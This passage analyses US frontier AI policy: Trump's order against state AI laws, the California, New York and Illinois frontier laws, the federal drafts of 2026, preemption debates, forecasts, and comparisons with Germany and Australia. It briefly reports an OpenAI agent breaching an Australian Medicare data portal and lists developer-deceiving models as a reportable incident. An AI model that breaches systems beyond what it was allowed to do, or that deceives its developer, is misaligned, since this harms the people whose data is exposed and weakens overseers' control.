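President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. A president cannot override a state law by order alone, so he relied on lawsuits and federal funding. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance by arguing that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. He also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and to withhold certain broadband funds from states that have them. The federal government had similarly used highway money to raise drinking ages, but Congress had written that condition into law, whereas no statute made broadband money depend on a state's AI laws.

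The best-known lawsuit since the order is xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI Act, which the Justice Department moved to join. No court decided whether the act was lawful, because Colorado replaced it first. The case suggests that federal pressure can help change a state law without a court ruling, although Colorado's governor also wanted to change it.

The order did not stop the frontier AI laws. California's took effect three weeks later, and New York and Illinois completed theirs in the following months. Large developers supported the Illinois law, so a federal lawsuit against it would have had little support.

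In March 2026 the White House recommended a federal law that would preempt state AI laws imposing "undue burdens". It also wanted to keep states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumers and children, and would still decide how to use AI themselves in areas such as policing and public education.

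This last exception matters for the systems that states buy. The moratorium's successors have all left state purchasing largely alone, so the federal government tolerates what states have bought, as the fourth link of the claim predicts. But the early purchases are probably not the reason. Federal lawmakers mostly want to protect AI developers from regulation, so they have little reason to stop states from buying those developers' products.

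The main federal measure on frontier models so far is another executive order, which Trump signed in early June 2026. It invites developers to share new models with the government before release so that officials can test them for security risks. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not follow the states' approach of published safety frameworks and incident reports.

### From the state laws to the federal drafts

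Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, in June. Seven weeks later they introduced a revised and much shorter bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) concluded that the June draft closely follows the state frontier laws, and the July bill follows them in more places.

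| Subject | State laws | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Same | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Same numbers, not limited to one incident | Same numbers, in one incident |
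| Theft of a model's weights | Reportable only if it causes harm | Reportable | Reportable |
| Model deceives its developer | Reportable if it raises catastrophic risk | Not listed | Reportable if it raises catastrophic risk |
| Incident deadline | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Audit | Illinois only: yearly, of compliance | Every six months, of compliance and adequacy | Yearly, of compliance; for the largest developers also of adequacy, at least every six months |
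| Registration | New York and Illinois | No | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | California and Illinois | Protected | No provision |
| Emergency orders | No | No | Yes |

The changes to the federal text between June and July are the best evidence that state law shaped it. The sponsors restored the states' limit to a single incident and their rule on deceptive models. They replaced California's deadline with the shorter one used by New York and Illinois, and added those two states' registration scheme. The yearly audit closely matches the one in Illinois, including the matters the auditor must cover and the 30-day deadline for publishing the results.

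An explanatory document from Trahan's office said the June draft would "federalize" the three state laws, according to Roll Call. Caleb Knapp of the advocacy group Secure AI Now praised the July bill for building on the states' work, in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The state laws had adopted company practices and the threshold from President Biden's 2023 order, so some of what Congress would copy did not originate in the states.

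Three changes go beyond the state laws or depart from them:

- *Who is covered.* Suppose a company earns $400 million a year and has spent $1.5 billion on AI in three years. It is not a large developer under the state laws but would be one under the July bill. A company with yearly revenue of $600 million and $700 million in AI spending over three years would be the reverse case. The bill therefore catches heavily funded start-ups that have few customers. It also lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them.
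- *Whether a framework is good enough.* The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which the states mostly leave to the companies. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, a licensed verifier would also judge whether the safeguards are adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That leaves a lot to judgment, since nobody has an agreed way to measure either side.
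- *Stopping a model.* The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

New York's legislature had passed a ban on releasing dangerous models before the governor bargained it away, so the idea of stopping a release was not new. But the states' weak common template did not constrain the federal drafters, who copied the parts they liked and added the emergency power, which no state has enacted. Replacing the template would also have cost companies little, because only New York's and Illinois's registration schemes and California's reporting office would have become redundant.

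The Senate's negotiators were moving further away from the state texts. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were discussing a bill in September 2026 that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would let the government block the release of certain models, allow companies to challenge the decision in federal court, and override state AI laws. The negotiators still disagreed over who should run the safety tests and had published no text.

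### How much state law each draft would displace

Each attempt at preemption covered fewer state laws than the last, though the duration did not shrink each time. The moratorium would have covered nearly all state AI laws for ten years. The June draft covered laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concluded that the draft could preempt all three frontier laws. Trahan's office also named California's law on disclosing training data and part of its law on watermarks.

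The June wording was hard to apply. In the Future of Privacy Forum's example, a rule on how a company offers a chatbot to the public concerns deployment, which states could still regulate, but a rule that forces the company to train the model differently may concern development.

The July bill would instead bar states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reports. States could still regulate the use of AI, protect minors and set the terms for their own purchases. California's training data law would probably survive, because its purpose is not to reveal catastrophic risks. The whistleblower rules of California and Illinois would probably survive too, since whistleblowing is not one of the three areas.

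The July ban has no end date, and it is unclear which duties count as "new". If the word refers to duties that states create after the federal act, the three existing state laws could stay in force, but if it refers to anything beyond what federal law requires, states could enforce little of them. The sponsors want a uniform rule, which suggests the second reading, but a court would have to decide. The ban on state incident reporting also covers incidents involving any AI model, while federal law requires reports only for frontier models, so states could be unable to ask for reports about smaller models.

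The narrower scope won over some opponents. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft because it would have kept states from passing even light transparency rules, but endorsed the July bill, according to Capitol Releases. State authority again limited what the sponsors could propose. They narrowed the preemption to gain support, just as the moratorium's supporters had shortened the moratorium.

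### What a floor or a ceiling would do to audits in Illinois

Illinois will require yearly audits from January 2028. A federal law's effect on them would depend on whether it includes its own audit requirement and whether it allows states to set stricter rules.

| Federal law | As a floor | As a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | Illinois audits from 2028 | No state or federal audit duty |
| Yearly audit of compliance | Federal audits; Illinois may ask for more | Federal audits; Illinois may not ask for more |

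If Congress set a minimum standard without audits and let states go further, the Illinois audit rule would still affect what companies do nationwide. If Congress instead copied California's act, which doesn't require audits, and barred states from adding their own rules, it would abolish the strictest part of the state laws before anyone had tried it.

A federal ceiling with audits would preserve the substance of today's Illinois rule but prevent the state from improving it. If the first reports in 2028 showed that companies were faithfully following weak frameworks, a federal floor would let Illinois require auditors to judge the quality of the frameworks as well. Under the July bill, only the federal government could add that requirement, and it would apply only to the very largest developers. A floor would also let Illinois accept an equally strict federal audit in place of its own.

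The June draft's ban on state laws and its system of licensed verifiers would both have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them. If they had lapsed, Illinois could probably have enforced its audits again, but companies would have had to switch audit systems.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that the June draft could displace state laws before the federal replacement existed, because evaluation methods and certified assessors would take years to build. The July bill has a similar gap. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, the ban on state rules would apply at once, but the government would have until late August to set up incident reporting, and large developers would have until March 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. If the ban covers existing laws, California could not enforce its framework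 rule during that year. Most companies would probably leave their frameworks online because they also need them for Europe, but no American regulator could penalise a company for breaking its promises.

### One national rule or many

Supporters of a single rule argue that fifty different ones would be costly. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor of the July bill, contrasts its uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork" in a statement on Capitol Releases. This is a fair description of AI laws in general, since even the state chatbot laws differ in whom they cover. The complaint is much weaker for frontier AI, because one set of documents can satisfy all three states. It would be stronger if Michigan passed its bill, which is quite different.

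A better argument for federal control is that states are poorly placed to do some of the work. A state agency cannot easily assess whether a model helps people build biological weapons, because the relevant knowledge is partly classified, and it cannot negotiate with other countries. An order to suspend a model affects the whole country, so the federal government is the natural body to issue it. But these reasons support a federal testing agency and emergency powers more than they support a ban on state disclosure rules, which require no classified knowledge.

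Opponents of preemption reply that states act when Congress does not. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the June draft would turn the existing state floor into a federal ceiling and called it a "generational mistake". The long record of failed federal privacy bills supports his concern, because if Congress never updated the ceiling, nobody could respond to new risks. ARI has a stake in the debate, since it campaigns for state AI laws with money from donors concerned with AI safety, but it accepts preemption that is narrow and conditional. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) acknowledges progress in the July bill. The group wants the government to provide independent checks at first, because no private market for them exists yet.

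LawAI, a legal research organisation, took a similar position on the June draft. It called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but thought Congress should not pass it in that form. It would welcome a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The July bill narrowed preemption and strengthened federal powers, but it made the ban on state rules permanent.

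Some conservatives also oppose preemption. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Opposition within their own party helps explain why Republicans could not pass a preemption law while they controlled both chambers.

Many of the others disagree over how much to trust Congress to revise its own law. A federal ceiling would do little harm and save some duplicated work if Congress updated the thresholds and duties every few years, but keeping state law would be safer, despite some inconsistency, if Congress legislated once and then stalled. An expiry date like the one in the June draft is a compromise between the two views, because Congress must either act again or return the subject to the states.

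### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. The July bill, H.R. 9925, was still before House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Any bill not passed by 3 January lapses and must be reintroduced in the new Congress.

Two House plans from November 2026 take the opposite approach to preemption. They would set minimum national standards and keep stronger state laws in force. Under either plan, Illinois could keep its audits and other states could go further, so companies would not get the uniformity they have sought since 2025.

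The new majority cannot decide this alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who wants federal law to override state rules, can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favour light regulation. The veto also protects the states in one respect, since Democrats have little reason to give up state laws for a weak federal one, and those laws stay in force if the two sides cannot agree.

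## Forecasts: what the evidence predicts for frontier AI

The November elections have led to opposite forecasts for Congress. Londono expects a light federal AI law, but Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a law stronger than the July bill in the first few months of 2027. The law Hashim expects would require testing and approval of the most powerful models and ban fewer state rules than the July bill.

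Hashim wrote the day after the election, when Democrats seemed likely to hold up to 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. They would then need only four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, but 11 senators and 29 representatives to override a veto, so his forecast depends on Trump's signature. He thinks Trump may blame his advisers for the defeat, and that AI companies will soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president. This is largely a guess about Trump's reaction, and Hashim concedes that nothing is certain with him.

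### Four predictions for the state template

The safety framework that California, New York and Illinois require could become the most that any American government asks for. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills have failed, while modest ones that match what companies already did have become law. The law firm Akerman warned in June 2026 that if a court struck down the Illinois law or the state repealed it, states might have little room left to regulate generative AI.

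Others expect the duties to keep growing. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes the three laws as layers, in which California requires disclosure, New York adds an oversight office and Illinois adds audits. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, reports that California will soon certify independent evaluators and that New York's governor wants to build on the RAISE Act. Trahan sponsors the federal bill and benefits if the effort seems to have momentum, but certification would be a real addition in California, which requires no audits.

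A federal law could also replace the state ones. Akerman reports that Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois law in the state's House, told reporters that "the states shouldn't be doing this" and that laws like his make federal action more likely. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, would accept a trade in which federal duties on disclosure, incidents and audits displace only the matching state laws.

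Finally, the rules could fragment. FAI's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) reported in January that states had several rival frameworks each for algorithmic pricing and AI transparency. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to outlast the midterms, though the elections could bring a federal standard. Most of the evidence for fragmentation concerns subjects other than frontier AI, so frontier developers could still face a common rule.

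The next state law will help show which of these predictions is right. Massachusetts's bill would not require audits, so its passage would suggest that Illinois went further than most states want to. Virginia and Connecticut have ordered studies of independent verification, as the trade group CCIA urged Illinois to do. If those studies lead to audit laws, the duties will probably keep growing.

### A baseline from older state policies

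Connor and Clauset's 170 state policies, 81 of which became national, provide a starting point. The number of states that had adopted a policy when the federal government acted was spread almost evenly from 1 to 50, so about 6% of the 81, or roughly five policies, became national after three or fewer states had adopted them. That is about 3% of all 170.

Three states now have frontier AI laws, but there is no federal one. If cases in which the federal government acted after one or two states are excluded, the chance of a federal rule at any later time is about 47%, compared with 48% at the outset. The chance that it comes while ten or fewer states have such a law is about 8%. Based on this record alone, the most likely outcome over the next few years is more state laws and no federal one.

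California signed its law in September 2025 and Illinois signed its own in July 2026. Connor and Clauset's logistic curve, drawn through those two dates, predicts that five states will have laws by early December 2026 and 25 by spring 2028. There are still three. The shortfall is weak evidence of a slowdown, because most legislatures finish their main work in the spring. It mainly shows that a curve drawn through two dates is unreliable.

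Federal action will probably come sooner than the baseline implies, because the number of states matters less for frontier AI than for most policies. One document satisfies every state that adopts the template, so a developer has almost as much reason to ask for a federal law after three states as after thirty. Akerman estimates that the Illinois law covers perhaps a dozen companies, few enough for one federal office to supervise. Federal interest also came early, with Obernolte and Trahan releasing their draft a month before Illinois's governor signed the third state law.

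### What forecasters have said

There seems to be no survey of experts on whether Congress will displace the state frontier laws, so the published numbers come from forecasting sites. By July 2026, 820 volunteers had given probabilities for Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*. A related question about mandatory safety checks appears beside Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025).

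People bet real money on Kalshi and Polymarket. A price of 17 cents for a contract that pays one dollar implies a 17% chance of the event. ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026* gives the Kalshi price, and ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027* gives the Polymarket price. Manifold uses play money in markets such as *Will the US enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027*, *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation* and *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028*.

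| Event | Forecast | When | Participation | Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute or order imposing AI safety requirements in 2026 | 26% | May 2026 | 34 traders | Manifold |
| Same | 21% | July 2026 | 820 forecasters | Metaculus |
| Law regulating AI by 1 January 2027 | 17% | June 2026 | About $7,100 in bets | Kalshi |
| AI safety law by the end of 2026 | 9% | June 2026 | About $99,000 in bets | Polymarket |
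| Law preempting state AI rules by 3 January 2027 | 24% | March 2026 | 13 traders | Manifold |
| Mandatory federal safety checks before 20 January 2029 | 25% | November 2025 | 108 forecasters | Metaculus |
| Broad moratorium on state AI rules before 2030 | 34% | December 2025 | 5 traders | Manifold |
| Federal law displacing major parts of SB 53 by November 2028 | 50% | Undated | 1 trader | Manifold |

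All the dated forecasts predate the elections. The forecast closest to the subject, on SB 53, is the least informative, because its 50% is probably just the market's opening price. For the Metaculus question, an executive order counts only if it requires something of companies because of a model's general capabilities. Trump's June order does not seem to qualify, because it is voluntary.

Earlier forecasts that Congress would not act on AI proved right. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, the crowd gave a 1% chance of a federal AI regulation law in 2025. Good Judgment Open showed a 3% chance of the Senate passing that year's moratorium. But predicting that Congress will not act within a few months is easy, and success at it is weak evidence that forecasters can tell when Congress will act.

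The real-money prices give a rough estimate of the chance of a law in the next Congress. Polymarket's price in early June implied a 9% chance of a law within about seven months. At a constant rate, the chance of a law in 2027 or 2028 would be 28% (1 − 0.91^3.46, since the two years contain almost three and a half such periods). The same calculation turns Kalshi's 17% into 47%, though that price rests on very few bets. Both markets may also count laws that have nothing to do with frontier developers.

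The elections should raise these figures, although the same president would have to sign the law. In September, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that Congress was more willing to regulate AI development, but warned that this might not happen quickly. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) argued in June that preempting state laws would take a bipartisan compromise, and the veto means that it still would. A federal frontier law seems to have an even chance of being enacted by the end of 2028, much sooner than the older state policies would suggest.

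Such a law would almost certainly include the states' disclosure rules, which both House texts borrowed and Trahan now calls "table stakes". It is much less certain to bar states from adding to those rules.

The courts could settle part of the dispute first. The 2025 State of AI report predicted that Trump would ban state AI laws by executive order and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. His order fell short of a ban, and the prediction about the Court is still unresolved. Akerman doubts that courts will examine the Illinois law seriously before mid-2027. It expects the law to survive a challenge based on interstate commerce, since the Supreme Court has urged "extreme caution" before striking down state laws that do not favour local businesses.

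### What could keep the template in place

The features that helped the template spread also make it easy to change. A dozen companies can each revise one document far more easily than dozens of police forces can replace their software.

The threshold of 10²⁶ training operations will probably be the first part of the template to become outdated. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two thirds each year, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. That developer would have no duties under any of the three laws, although its model could do the same harm. Legislators can change the number without changing the duties, and California already requires a yearly review of its definitions, so an outdated threshold is more a reason to amend the template than to abandon it.

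Models are also replaced within months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and had a model of the same class, Fable 5, in public use by June. This keeps a government from depending on one model, as Hamburg's LLMoin showed, but it does less to weaken a rule on developers, because the framework binds the company and automatically covers each new model.

The audits are more likely to become hard to change. From 2028 developers in Illinois will choose and pay their own auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete by giving their customers the least trouble. Illinois's act gives no agency explicit power to write detailed audit rules, so correcting a lenient practice would probably take a new law. By the time one passed, the audit firms would have staff, methods and customers to protect. Congress can therefore design an audit system much more freely before January 2028 than a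 few years later.

The states built their template from companies' voluntary commitments, but it could also stop drawing on them. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making such commitments and to check them against what they tell Congress and state attorneys general. Companies that follow this advice will leave later lawmakers fewer tested practices to copy.

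### How two incidents reopened the questions

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict Mythos Preview changed federal policy within weeks. According to CSIS, the White House considered requiring a review of powerful models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe". The June order made the review voluntary, but Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to early government testing, as Anthropic and OpenAI already had.

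On 12 June the federal government went further, using export controls to bar foreign nationals from Mythos and Fable 5. Bullock explains that in practice this forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from the public, and that the government used powers written for other purposes and gave the company no proper procedure. Nothing in the three state laws would have led to that order. When an incident seemed urgent, officials turned to testing and access controls, and the states' focus on disclosure did not stop them.

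The restriction also led to new draft legislation. Trahan wrote that Mythos persuaded her to support the draft with Obernolte, who had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. In September, LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* linked the Senate talks to recent cyber incidents and an Anthropic researcher's resignation. Eight months after the Mythos announcement, Congress still had not passed a frontier AI law. Incidents seem to change what lawmakers propose much faster than what they enact.

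The second incident exposed a gap in the template. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The American states' reporting deadlines should prevent such a long delay, but the states' definition of a critical safety incident is probably too narrow to cover a breach with minor effects.

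Trahan's planned revision of the July bill would require developers to report near misses as well as critical incidents. Depending on how the bill defines a near miss, this could cover a case like Medicare's. The revision would also give independent evaluators embedded access to the largest companies and let the government order specific corrections or pause a model. If Congress adopts these additions, the state template will remain the base of a stricter law. A serious incident at a company that had fully followed its framework would weaken the case for the template more, because it would suggest that disclosure and compliance audits are not enough.

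### Prospects in Germany and Australia

German states have little room to set rules for frontier developers, because the EU's AI Act already sets them. The European Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models, and a federal law, the KI-MIG, names the German authorities that enforce other parts of the act. The federal government is building an AI safety institute with its information security office and network regulator at the core, according to LawAI. By early August 2026, a ministry spokesperson said this core was already at work.

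The Länder will therefore influence frontier AI mainly as buyers, and their choices may become hard to reverse, as their choices of police software did. If the EU changes developers' duties, the new rules will apply in all sixteen Länder at once, regardless of what each has bought.

In Australia, no state seems to be planning a law on frontier developers. In September 2024 the federal government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI and for the most capable general-purpose models. Its *National AI Plan* (2025) set that approach aside, relied mainly on existing laws and provided for an AI Safety Institute. After the Medicare breach, Information Age reported that the government was planning a crackdown. Australia's first rules for frontier developers will therefore probably be national.

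The Australian states would then have little influence on the text, although they could add conditions to their own contracts. California, New York and Illinois may influence it more. The large developers already write safety frameworks for American and European regulators, and Australia's federal parliament could ask for the same documents at little cost to the companies. The Medicare breach would probably have fallen outside the American definitions, so Australia has a reason to widen them if it borrows the text.
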